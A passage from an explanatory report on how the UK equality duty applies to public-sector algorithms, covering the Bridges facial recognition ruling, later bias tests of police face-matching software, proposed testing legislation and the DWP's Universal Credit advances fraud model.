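- It cannot delegate the duty.
- The duty continues after the policy starts.
- If the authority lacks relevant information, it must acquire it, which will often mean consulting the groups concerned.
- Once a court is satisfied that the authority has rigorously considered the effect on equality, the authority decides how much weight to give it.

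The duty to acquire missing information decided the case. An authority has to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know about how a policy might affect people of different races or sexes. The judges said that what the duty demands depends on the context, and that it "does not require the impossible".

The Court of Appeal also rejected the High Court's view that ongoing review was good enough because this was a trial. If anything, it said, gathering information is more important before or during a trial. That seems right, since the point of a trial is to learn how something works.

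### 290 alerts and no total

Dominic Edgell, the constable who had analysed the results, looked at the events between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018. The software raised 290 alerts in that period, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. Men accounted for 188 of the alerts, of which 124 (66%) were false. Women accounted for 102, of which 84 (82%) were false.

Edgell did not think the difference between 66% and 82% showed bias. He attributed it to two women on the watchlists whom the supplier would call "lambs", people whose faces are so generic that the software keeps matching them with strangers. He classed 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias either.

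The appeal judges said these were the wrong statistics. To know whether the software made more mistakes with women, Edgell needed to know how many women and men had walked past the cameras, and he had no record of that. An invented total shows why it matters. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 faces and raised the same 208 false alerts:

| Invented crowd | False alerts as a share of men's faces | False alerts as a share of women's faces |
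|---|---|---|
| 60,000 men, 40,000 women | 124 ÷ 60,000 = 0.207% | 84 ÷ 40,000 = 0.21% |
| 80,000 men, 20,000 women | 124 ÷ 80,000 = 0.155% | 84 ÷ 20,000 = 0.42% |

In the first crowd, men and women are almost equally likely to set off a false alert. In the second, a woman is about 2.7 times as likely as a man to do so. Edgell's figures are equally consistent with both crowds.

The figures do not prove bias against women either, although 82% looks worse than 66%. The share of alerts that are false depends partly on how many wanted people walk past. If few of the women on the watchlist came into town, there would be few correct alerts for women, and false ones would make up most of the total. In the first crowd, for example, 82% of the women's alerts are false even though the software makes no more mistakes per face with women than with men.

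The "lambs", people whose faces the software treats as generic, do not settle whether it was biased by sex. A face counts as generic only because of how the software measures it, so the force would have needed to check whether this happened more often with women's faces than with men's.

The figures on ethnicity are weaker still. If 98.5% of 208 false alerts involved white north Europeans, only about three involved anybody else, and one more would have raised the rate for everybody else by a third. The figures also depend on the watchlist. The software can only mistake a passer-by for somebody on it, so a mostly white watchlist will tend to produce false alerts that mostly involve white people, even if the software performs badly on other faces.

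Jain had said a proper study would analyse the match scores of men and women whether or not they set off an alert. The force's barrister replied that nobody could know the make-up of the crowd, because the software deleted the data to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias, "which needs to be tested". They also pointed out that Edgell was not an expert on the technical side of the software. The force could not use the limit on impossible demands as a defence, because even though it could not know the make-up of the crowds in Cardiff, it could have asked specialists to test the software on people whose sex and ethnicity they knew.

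### Why the officer's check was no answer

At least two people, one of them a police officer, have to decide to act on a match before anyone approaches a member of the public. The High Court called the operator's review of the match a "failsafe", but the Court of Appeal found it insufficient for several reasons. The duty concerns the process the force follows in deciding to use the software, so a safeguard in how officers operate it cannot replace enquiries the force never made. People also make mistakes when they compare faces. Juries in criminal trials hear a standard warning about mistaken identification, especially by a witness who has never seen the person before, and an operator reviewing a match is in the same position. Finally, Bridges's main complaint was that the force had not obtained information about possible bias, and the operator's review did not provide it.

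The officers' check may not remove a bias in the software. If officers wrongly confirm one false match in ten, the 208 false alerts lead to about 21 mistaken approaches, which is far fewer for both men and women. But if the real crowd is like the second invented one, a woman is still 2.7 times as likely as a man to be approached by mistake. The gap would close only if officers were better at spotting the software's mistakes with women's faces than with men's.

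An officer also cannot check a match that the software fails to make. The force's watchlists included missing and vulnerable people, so software that overlooked women or Black people more often could harm them without anyone noticing.

The High Court still had a point, because human review reduces the damage a biased system can do. Once a force has test results, human review is a good reason to conclude that the risk is tolerable, but it does not explain why the force in Bridges had no results.

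### The supplier's confidential data

On appeal the force also relied on a witness statement from Paul Roberts, the head of facial recognition at the NEC subsidiary that supplied the software. The judges noted that the force had obtained this statement in November 2018 to answer Bridges's claim, not on its own initiative to meet the duty.

Roberts said that NEC trained the algorithm in its laboratories and released an improved version about once a year. He said the training photographs contained roughly equal numbers of men and women, and a wide range of ethnicities from different regions. He would not disclose the exact make-up, size or sources of the data, because NEC considered them commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this information was not enough to rule out bias, but he acknowledged that without the data he could not say that the software discriminated either.

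The judges left that dispute unresolved and looked at what the force had done. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. NEC's wish for secrecy "may be understandable", they said, but it did not enable a public authority to meet a duty it could not delegate.

The force may have had more control over access to the training data than it suggested. According to Squires and colleagues, it does not seem to have asked for a contractual right to see the data, even in confidence. A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, and NEC presumably wanted to keep a police force that was leading the national trials as a customer.

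It is less clear whether a force must see the training data. Jain thought it must, and the judges seem to have accepted that NEC's secrecy had prevented a test of the software. But training data is only indirect evidence of bias, since software trained on equal numbers of men and women may still do worse with women. A laboratory can measure error rates by running known faces through the finished product. The judges' reference to "independent verification" appears to leave room for such a test.

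### What the judges left for forces to do

The judges concluded that South Wales Police had "not done all that they reasonably could" to fulfil the duty. They added that, because the technology was "novel and controversial", they "would hope" that every force intending to use it would want to satisfy itself that it had done everything reasonable to make sure its software had no racial or gender bias.

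The judges did not say which test to run, who should run it, how many faces to include, or how much higher one group's error rate could be than another's. Other forces are bound by section 149 as the judges interpreted it. The judges' stated hope is advice, though a force that ignored it would risk another lawsuit.

The Court of Appeal's order only declared that the force had broken the law. It did not ban the force from using the cameras, cancel any decision or award damages, and each side paid its own costs. The parties had agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed but disagreed on its wording, and the judges chose the version the police proposed. Besides the equality breach, the court found that the force had breached privacy and data protection law, mainly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The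 police did not seek to appeal.

### Who has to test

*Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) concludes that *Bridges* puts the burden on the government to find out whether its algorithms discriminate, at least where there is a credible risk of discrimination. Under the High Court's approach, the paper argues, a public body could have ignored such a risk by gathering no evidence.

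Maxwell and Tomlinson also thought the judges had examined the force's conduct more closely than usual. Officials can normally decide for themselves how far to investigate before making a decision, and a court will intervene only if their choice was unreasonable. In Bridges, the judges asked whether the force had done everything it reasonably could. They considered what information the force needed and ruled out Edgell's statistics on that ground. They also considered who was competent to assess the software, which counted against both Edgell and the manufacturer. Maxwell and Tomlinson inferred that a public body without the necessary expertise may have to bring in an independent expert.

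The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the UK government's data ethics body, read the ruling in a similar way. Its *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) described an "increasing consensus" that public bodies must test their algorithms for direct and indirect discrimination.

The police must test for bias. A force that tests and finds a gap has not automatically lost a discrimination case. Bridges still had to persuade the judges that the police had done too little, but that was far easier than proving bias, because the force had no adequate test to show them.

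It is uncertain how far this extends beyond facial recognition. Jain could point to research showing that these systems were often biased. Someone challenging the invented council's fraud software might find no research on it, particularly if a contractor had built it for that council alone. Maxwell and Tomlinson say a court could insist on the same expert analysis as in *Bridges*, or ask for less if the apparent risk was lower. They think the reasoning in *Bridges* favours the stricter approach.

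The judges' account of the duty's purpose supports them, since an authority can overlook information about any kind of system. But the judges relied on Jain's evidence about facial recognition in general, and Ewert had to give some reason to doubt the prison service's tools. In practice, a modest reason for doubt is probably enough, because it is well known that a model trained on past decisions can repeat the inequalities in them, and most fraud models learn from past investigations.

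### A duty that leaves the result open

The force said after the ruling that nothing in it fundamentally undermined the use of facial recognition to protect the public. Zalnieriute largely agrees, and criticises the ruling for that reason. She says the court imposed "minimal formalistic requirements", left it unclear what steps would satisfy the duty, and did not demand transparency about the software. She argues that the judges legitimised the technology's expansion by approving it in principle. She would limit the police to open-source facial recognition bought under published contracts. She accepts, though, that commercial secrecy could rule out a product if it stopped a public body from meeting the duty.

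The police could meet the duty and still keep software they knew was biased, as the hypothetical council could with its earnings variable. If a test showed that women set off false alerts at 2.7 times the men's rate, senior officers could consider raising the threshold, find that they would then miss a tenth of the wanted people they now catch, and change nothing.

In *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a 2008 case about the closure of a disabled pensioner's local post office, the court also held that due regard "does not impose a duty to achieve results". The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland quotes another passage from the judgment, which lets the authority decide how much weight to give competing factors unless its assessment is unreasonable or irrational. A woman whom the police stopped by mistake would have to rely instead on the ban on indirect discrimination,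 and the force would say that the gap was justified.

The Court of Appeal anticipated part of this objection. The judges agreed that the duty is one of "process and not outcome", but thought good processes still mattered because they tend to produce better decisions, make public authorities accountable, and reassure people of every race and sex that somebody has considered their interests. They also said that public concern about relations between the police and ethnic minorities had not diminished since the Stephen Lawrence inquiry. However, they cited no evidence that better processes lead to better decisions, and an authority can follow a careful process and still make a bad decision.

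The argument about accountability is more convincing. In 2019 nobody could criticise the force for tolerating a biased system, because nobody knew whether it had one. Senior officers who had to defend a figure like 2.7 in public might find it harder to change nothing, even if the law allowed it. But the judges did not order the force to publish any results, so this pressure depends on the figure becoming public.

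The ruling at least coincided with a long delay in the force's use of facial recognition. The order allowed the force to use its cameras again once it had fixed the defects, but it did not announce their return until April 2023, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). The equality ground cannot explain all of the delay, because the force also had to rewrite its policies on watchlists and locations.

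## Did police forces find and fix bias after Bridges?

In March 2023, South Wales Police received the results of an independent test of its facial recognition software on people whose sex and ethnicity the testers knew. The force had lacked such a test in court. A month later, it announced the return of its cameras. Testers have since found unequal effects, at least at some settings, in three facial recognition systems that British police use. In response, the Metropolitan Police raised its match threshold and kept it there, national police chiefs raised theirs but soon lowered it again, and Essex Police switched off its cameras for a time.

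### The test of the live cameras

In August 2021, a year after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, obtained Home Office money for a test. The Met and South Wales Police then hired the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. Both forces used a later version of NEC's NeoFace than the one Bridges had challenged. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the laboratory's work.

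In July and August 2022, 401 people walked past police cameras during four live operations in London and one in Cardiff. Most were extras from acting agencies, and the rest were police cadets under 18. Each wore a barcoded badge and made about ten walks, which gave the laboratory about 4,000 passes by known people. It later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. The list had equal numbers of women and men and of Asian, Black and white people. None of the participants was on it, so every alert they set off was false. The laboratory also replayed the video with the participants' own photographs added, to measure how often the software recognised people on the list.

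This design avoids the two weaknesses in the South Wales figures and does not require access to NEC's training data. The laboratory knew how many people from each group had passed the cameras, and the watchlist had an equally large pool of possible lookalikes for each group.

The table shows the results at five thresholds with the same camera settings. White participants made 45% of the walks, Black participants 29% and Asian participants 26%.

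| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Asian participants with a false alert | Black participants with a false alert | White participants with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the two lowest thresholds, the software confused Black participants with strangers far more often than it did white participants, and Mansfield concluded that chance could not explain the difference. At 0.60, the manufacturer's default, he found no statistically significant imbalance. He called the software equitable at that threshold and advised forces to use 0.60 or above.

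Mansfield's conclusion about the 0.60 threshold rests on very few people. When the laboratory repeated that run with settings that let the software use more faces, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist, and seven participants set off false alerts. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was white. If the errors were random, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5%. Unlikely patterns are easier to find after the results are in, but the same pattern appeared at the lower thresholds. The gap probably persists at 0.60, where false alerts are too rare to measure it properly. Few people would suffer from it, since with a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 people who pass.

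The software also missed some groups more than others. It recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%, a difference just short of statistical significance. It recognised participants aged 20 or under less often than older ones (84% against 90%). Mansfield put this down partly to crowding, because most of the cadets came on the busiest day and taller people hid shorter ones from the cameras.

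The Met eventually went further than his advice. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the force used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, 0.62 for about two weeks in July, and 0.64 from 25 July. On the laboratory's figures, the higher threshold meant missing about six more of every 100 wanted people who walked past, but false alerts almost disappeared. About one alert in 50 was false between January and early September 2024, but none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was. The force recorded 12 false alerts in the first nine months or so of 2025. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped because of a false match, sued two months before the force raised the threshold, so his lawsuit may have mattered as much as the test.

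A test also goes out of date when watchlists grow. In 2023 Mansfield noted that the Met had never used a watchlist of more than 10,000 people. A statistician at the equality regulator, the EHRC, later calculated that the average watchlist had 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025. A longer list gives the software more people it could mistake each passer-by for.

### The Police National Database

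Police also use retrospective facial recognition to identify suspects after a crime. An officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software lists the most similar faces from the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. A trained operator compares the pictures, and an investigating officer reviews any match. A false match can turn somebody in the database into a suspect.

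The journalists Wilding and Boffey pieced together this system's history in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The system received a new algorithm in 2021, and Home Office testers reported the next year that the new algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. They also found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

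In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review for the Home Office that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

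Officials almost certainly knew what they were giving up. They wrote in the documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, but had made the tool much less useful to the police.

### How large was the gap?

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published a new test of the algorithm, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The laboratory reused its photographs of the 401 participants and searched a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a match. Every product has its own scoring scale, so the Cognitec thresholds do not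 correspond to those for NeoFace.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white people | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, Asian people | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| False positives, Black people | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| False positives, Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
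| Correct matches found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At the 0.8 setting, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database wrongly returned another person about one time in ten. Wilding and Boffey reported that false matches for Black women were almost 100 times as common as for white women at certain settings. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the white rate at 0.8 seems to depend on a single false match in about 1,600 searches. But the difference between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

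The laboratory also estimated whom the software would wrongly put at the top of its list if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would be 29% of these false top matches, compared with 69% of the arrests used in the estimate. Asian men would be 27% of the false top matches but were 7% of arrests, and Black women would be 9% but were 1% of arrests.

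These figures come from a test database with equal numbers from each group. The real database is about 100 times as large, so it probably returns more false matches at any given threshold. Its different mix of people could also make the gaps between groups wider or narrower.

When the person was in the database and the laboratory applied no threshold, the software put the right photograph first in 99.9% of searches, with almost no difference between groups. That measure alone would have missed the problem, yet it was the laboratory's only basis for judging NEC's software equitable for retrospective searches in 2023. A force can therefore commission a respectable independent test and still learn nothing about who gets wrongly matched.

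### Was the reversal lawful?

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many genuine suspects the police lost, because neither figure separates right matches from wrong ones. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed every false match and lost about 8% of correct ones. But most of those photographs were sharp and front-facing. A grainy still from a shop camera tends to get a lower score even when the match is right, so forces may have lost many real leads.

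The police chiefs therefore had a reasonable concern, although Wilding and Boffey report only complaints from forces and give no count of suspects who got away. The chiefs could have checked a sample of the lost matches or tried an intermediate threshold. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97% of the correct matches and cut the rate of false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%.

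A higher threshold would not have removed every difference either. At 0.9, the software found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. These differences matter when the police are trying to identify somebody who is missing or dead.

The laboratory had found the bias that *Bridges* requires police to look for, and the officials clearly knew about the trade-off. Since the duty does not require a particular result, a claimant would have to argue that a few weeks of complaints did not amount to rigorous consideration, or that the chiefs had ignored obvious alternatives. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. No court appears to have ruled on the issue.

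The ban on discrimination is even less useful to the people affected. Someone the police question after a false match may never learn that software suggested their name. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council also refused to tell the journalists what threshold forces now use.

Few outsiders knew enough about the bias to object. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs, and called this "disappointing". The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, described "a concerning in-built bias". Section 149 requires a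 body to consider equality but not to tell regulators what it found.

The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest arising from a database search. But Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another man of south Asian heritage.

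The replacement algorithm comes from the company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the new algorithm has accurate settings with no significant difference between groups, and cites the public sector equality duty as a reason for testing. This is encouraging, but fairness will depend on the threshold that the police choose and whether they stick to it, since the old algorithm also had a setting at which nobody was falsely matched. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026. By November 2026 it was promising to make it available in 2027, so forces will have continued for more than two years to use software they knew was biased.

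### The Essex pause

Essex Police has deployed a live system from a different company, Corsight, since August 2024. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) is the force's own account, written by the detective superintendent who authorises the system's use. When the force chose the product, it relied on 2022 results from two American government agencies, which the supplier had passed on. Jennings explains that there was no national standard, so each force had to make "reasonable endeavours" to get independent results from its supplier.

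That was more than South Wales Police had done in 2017, but Essex Police still depended on evidence that the seller had chosen, and that evidence was about an algorithm rather than cameras in an Essex high street. The force later commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge, and national policing bodies commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the same software, but Essex used the cameras while it waited for the results. Jennings counts 76 deployments, which scanned about 2.6 million faces and led to 120 arrests. The software produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones.

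The Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the police vans in Chelmsford. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. False matches were very rare, but four of the six involved Black participants, who made up a quarter of the sample.

Suppose that errors fell at random and each had a one-in-four chance of involving a Black participant. The chance of at least four out of six would be:

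- exactly four: 15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² = 3.3%
- exactly five: 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 = 0.4%
- all six: 0.25⁶ = 0.02%

These add up to about 3.8%. The researchers wrote that the pattern was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", which is fair, but four errors are thin evidence. If one of them had involved someone else, the same calculation would give 17%, which few statisticians would find notable.

The finding about correct matches rests on more data and describes a less familiar kind of bias. The software was better at spotting Black people who were on the list. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past these cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. This doesn't harm innocent Black passers-by, but wanted white people get away more often, so the police enforce the law unequally.

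The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is more reassuring. The laboratory replayed its 2022 video through the Corsight software. At Essex's threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three participants set off a false alert, two of them Black and one Asian. The laboratory called the software equitable at 55 and at 63. It did not call it equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, because the gap between groups was significant and the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people.

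Essex Police stopped using the cameras after research that it had commissioned but could not control found possible bias. This is close to what the Court of Appeal had hoped for in 2020. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force stopped before the data protection regulator audited it. It also tells all forces to test routinely for bias from the software, its training data or the people on the watchlist.

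The restart is harder to assess. The force told Wilding and Booth that it had worked with the supplier to review the results and try to update the software, sought further academic advice, and revised its policies and procedures. According to Jennings, the force has kept the threshold at 55 throughout. The police's chief scientific adviser had advised against raising it, because the cameras would miss offenders who were a danger to the public. He also thought that lowering it to 51 would add few identifications relative to the number of extra false alarms.

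Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that in 22 deployments since the restart, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. This is little evidence that the force fixed anything. Before the pause, the system made about one false match per 650,000 faces, so an unchanged system would be expected to make only about half a false match in 353,000. Someone would have to repeat the Cambridge experiment to find out whether the gap in correct matches has closed.

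### A court case that left equality out

The next big legal challenge to live facial recognition did not rely on the duty. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker in London, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He proved who he was with a picture of his passport on his phone.

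Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met rewrote its policy during the case, and the claimants dropped their complaints about the old one under an agreement that included a payment to Thompson. They then challenged the new policy, dated September 2024, under the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom over where to put the cameras that the choice could be arbitrary.

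Holgate and Farbey rejected this on 21 April 2026. The policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where there is specific intelligence about a wanted person. It says who may be on each watchlist and requires a senior officer's approval. The judges thought these limits answered the Court of Appeal's criticism of South Wales Police's policy in *Bridges*.

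According to the judgment, the claimants raised no issue under section 149. Their barrister, who had also acted for Bridges, suggested that police might disproportionately place the cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted" and declined to find the policy unlawful on such "thin submissions". But they accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects might fail the human rights test.

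The Met's evidence on accuracy also went unchallenged. Its witness said the 2023 test had shown no statistically significant differences by sex or race, and nobody directed the judges to the text of the report. They therefore did not consider the imbalance at lower thresholds or the lower recognition rate for Black women.

The 2023 test probably helps explain why the claimants left the duty out. Bridges won because South Wales Police had no adequate test. The Met had one, as well as an equality impact assessment, and had raised its threshold above the recommended level. Thompson's own experience was also poor evidence of racial bias, since any facial recognition software may confuse brothers.

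Laboratory tests can't assess where police send the camera vans. Even perfectly accurate cameras would affect Black Londoners more if the Met parked them mostly in districts where Black people live, and section 149 also applies to the choice of location. William Page, a legal academic writing on the law blog Inforrm, called the weak discrimination argument "a missed opportunity".

Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* quotes Carlo as saying she and Thompson planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has since asked the public to support the appeal. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if the claimants win, the judges may have no reason to discuss the equality duty, because it was not part of the original claim.

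### The government's plan for mandatory testing

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to use technologies that have been rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog will oversee the police, help write a binding code of practice and, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. The law will also require facial recognition to be proportionate and officers to have reason to think wanted people could be in the area. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the rules will cover other public bodies and that the watchdog will take over the work of several existing ones.

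This would turn a principle that judges drew from section 149 into an explicit rule. Under that rule, Essex Police probably could not have started with only the supplier's American results. An injunction would also constrain a force more than the declaration in *Bridges*, which left South Wales Police to decide when it had done enough.

It is less clear that the plan would have changed what happened with the Police National Database. The Home Office had already commissioned independent tests, and the police chiefs had read the results. The announcement requires testing but sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups, and does not say that forces must publish their results or thresholds. If the code of practice does not cover these points either, a force could test its software, find a gap like the one at 0.8 and carry on without breaking any new rule that the watchdog could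 enforce in court.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, raised some of the same doubts. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he welcomed the plan and called the legislation urgent. But he said the plan lacked detail on what would go into the law and what into the code, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

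Webster expects the rules to come in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced when he wrote and apparently still had not by early December. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing, and the committee's *New inquiry* (2026) lists possible bias in facial recognition among the concerns. Meanwhile the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras.

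## What has the duty done about welfare and visa algorithms in Britain?

To check an algorithm for unequal effects, a benefits department has to study the claims it receives, often without knowing the claimants' race or religion, whereas laboratories tested police cameras by filming people whose sex and ethnicity they knew. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of Britain's benefits, has analysed one of its fraud models several times since 2023 and found unequal effects each time. It has kept using the model, and no court has ruled on whether that is lawful.

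### How the Advances model works

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment but can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the expected amount of that payment. The department granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

Advances have attracted a lot of fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, reported that the DWP suspected about 100,000 fraudulent requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million. In a data protection assessment, the DWP described another spike in fraud during the pandemic, when caseworkers could no longer meet applicants in person.

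The department began using the Advances model in 2021. Its developers trained it on past claims that fraud investigators had judged fraudulent or genuine, and it estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. The software sends high-probability requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines each one. According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in some low-risk requests so that employees do not assume everyone in the queue is a fraudster. Someone whose request is declined can make another, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

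If no fraud control stops a request, the department typically pays it the same day. When the model refers a request and an employee approves it, the median delay is one day, far shorter than the six weeks at the invented council, though a day matters to someone with no money for food. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and it leaves out honest people whose requests an employee wrongly refuses.

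### Which groups the model refers more often

The department runs a fairness analysis, which compares the model's referrals and errors across groups. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the February 2024 analysis, which found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what employees then decided. The department released the 11 pages under freedom of information law but blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which ages or nationalities the model picked out. It concluded that the differences raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination, because a person always makes the decision.

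In July 2025 DWP published a fuller version, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025 and uses two measures. One is the share of a group's requests that the model marks as high risk. The other is the share of those referrals that an employee then refuses, which the department counts as correct. The department divides each share by that of a comparison group, chosen because it is the largest. If the model referred 1% of requests from UK nationals and 2% from other people, the ratio would be 2. The department calls a difference notable if the ratio is above 1.25 or below 0.80.

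| Group | Compared with | Ratio for referrals | Ratio for correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
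| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were wrong more often. The problem starts at age 45, not at 35 as *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports, because people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group. The extreme figure for people aged 66 and over comes from 0.1% of the data. People that old can get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from tax credits, an older benefit, so the model may be treating unusual claims as suspicious.

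Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and employees refuse 20 of them. These figures are hypothetical because the department publishes neither rate. The model would then have needlessly delayed 80 honest people. Applying the ratios to 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, the model would refer 280 and employees would refuse about 32, so it would needlessly delay about 248 honest people, about three times as many.

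The department called the result for couples "good" because both ratios are below 1, which is a weak test. If the invented rates applied to single claimants, the model would refer 83 requests from couples and employees would refuse only four. It would needlessly delay 79 couples, about the same as the number of single people, while finding a fifth as much fraud among couples.

Referrals of non-UK nationals proved correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so the department can argue that the model refers more non-UK nationals because fraud is more common among them. But the model still delays honest non-UK nationals more than twice as often as honest UK nationals. A referral counts as correct whenever an employee refused the request. If employees find foreign documents harder to verify, they will wrongly refuse more requests, and the analysis will count each mistake as a correct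 referral. The department's data protection assessment warned of a related risk, that the training data might contain "socially constructed biases".

The department itself cautions that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a high refusal rate for one group in these figures does not mean that genuine members of that group commit more fraud.

The department accepted that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for older claimants and promised to retrain it, but found only "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. This probably satisfies section 149 on age, because officials measured the gap, considered it and chose a remedy. The delay in retraining is harder to defend, because the department retrains the model if an analysis finds disparities, according to the transparency record, and Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit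 Claims* reports that every analysis since at least July 2023 had found some.

### Is the model three times better than chance?

The department defends the model partly on the ground that it is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random check. Analysts calculated this figure by dividing the share of the model's referrals that employees refused by the share they refused in a random sample.

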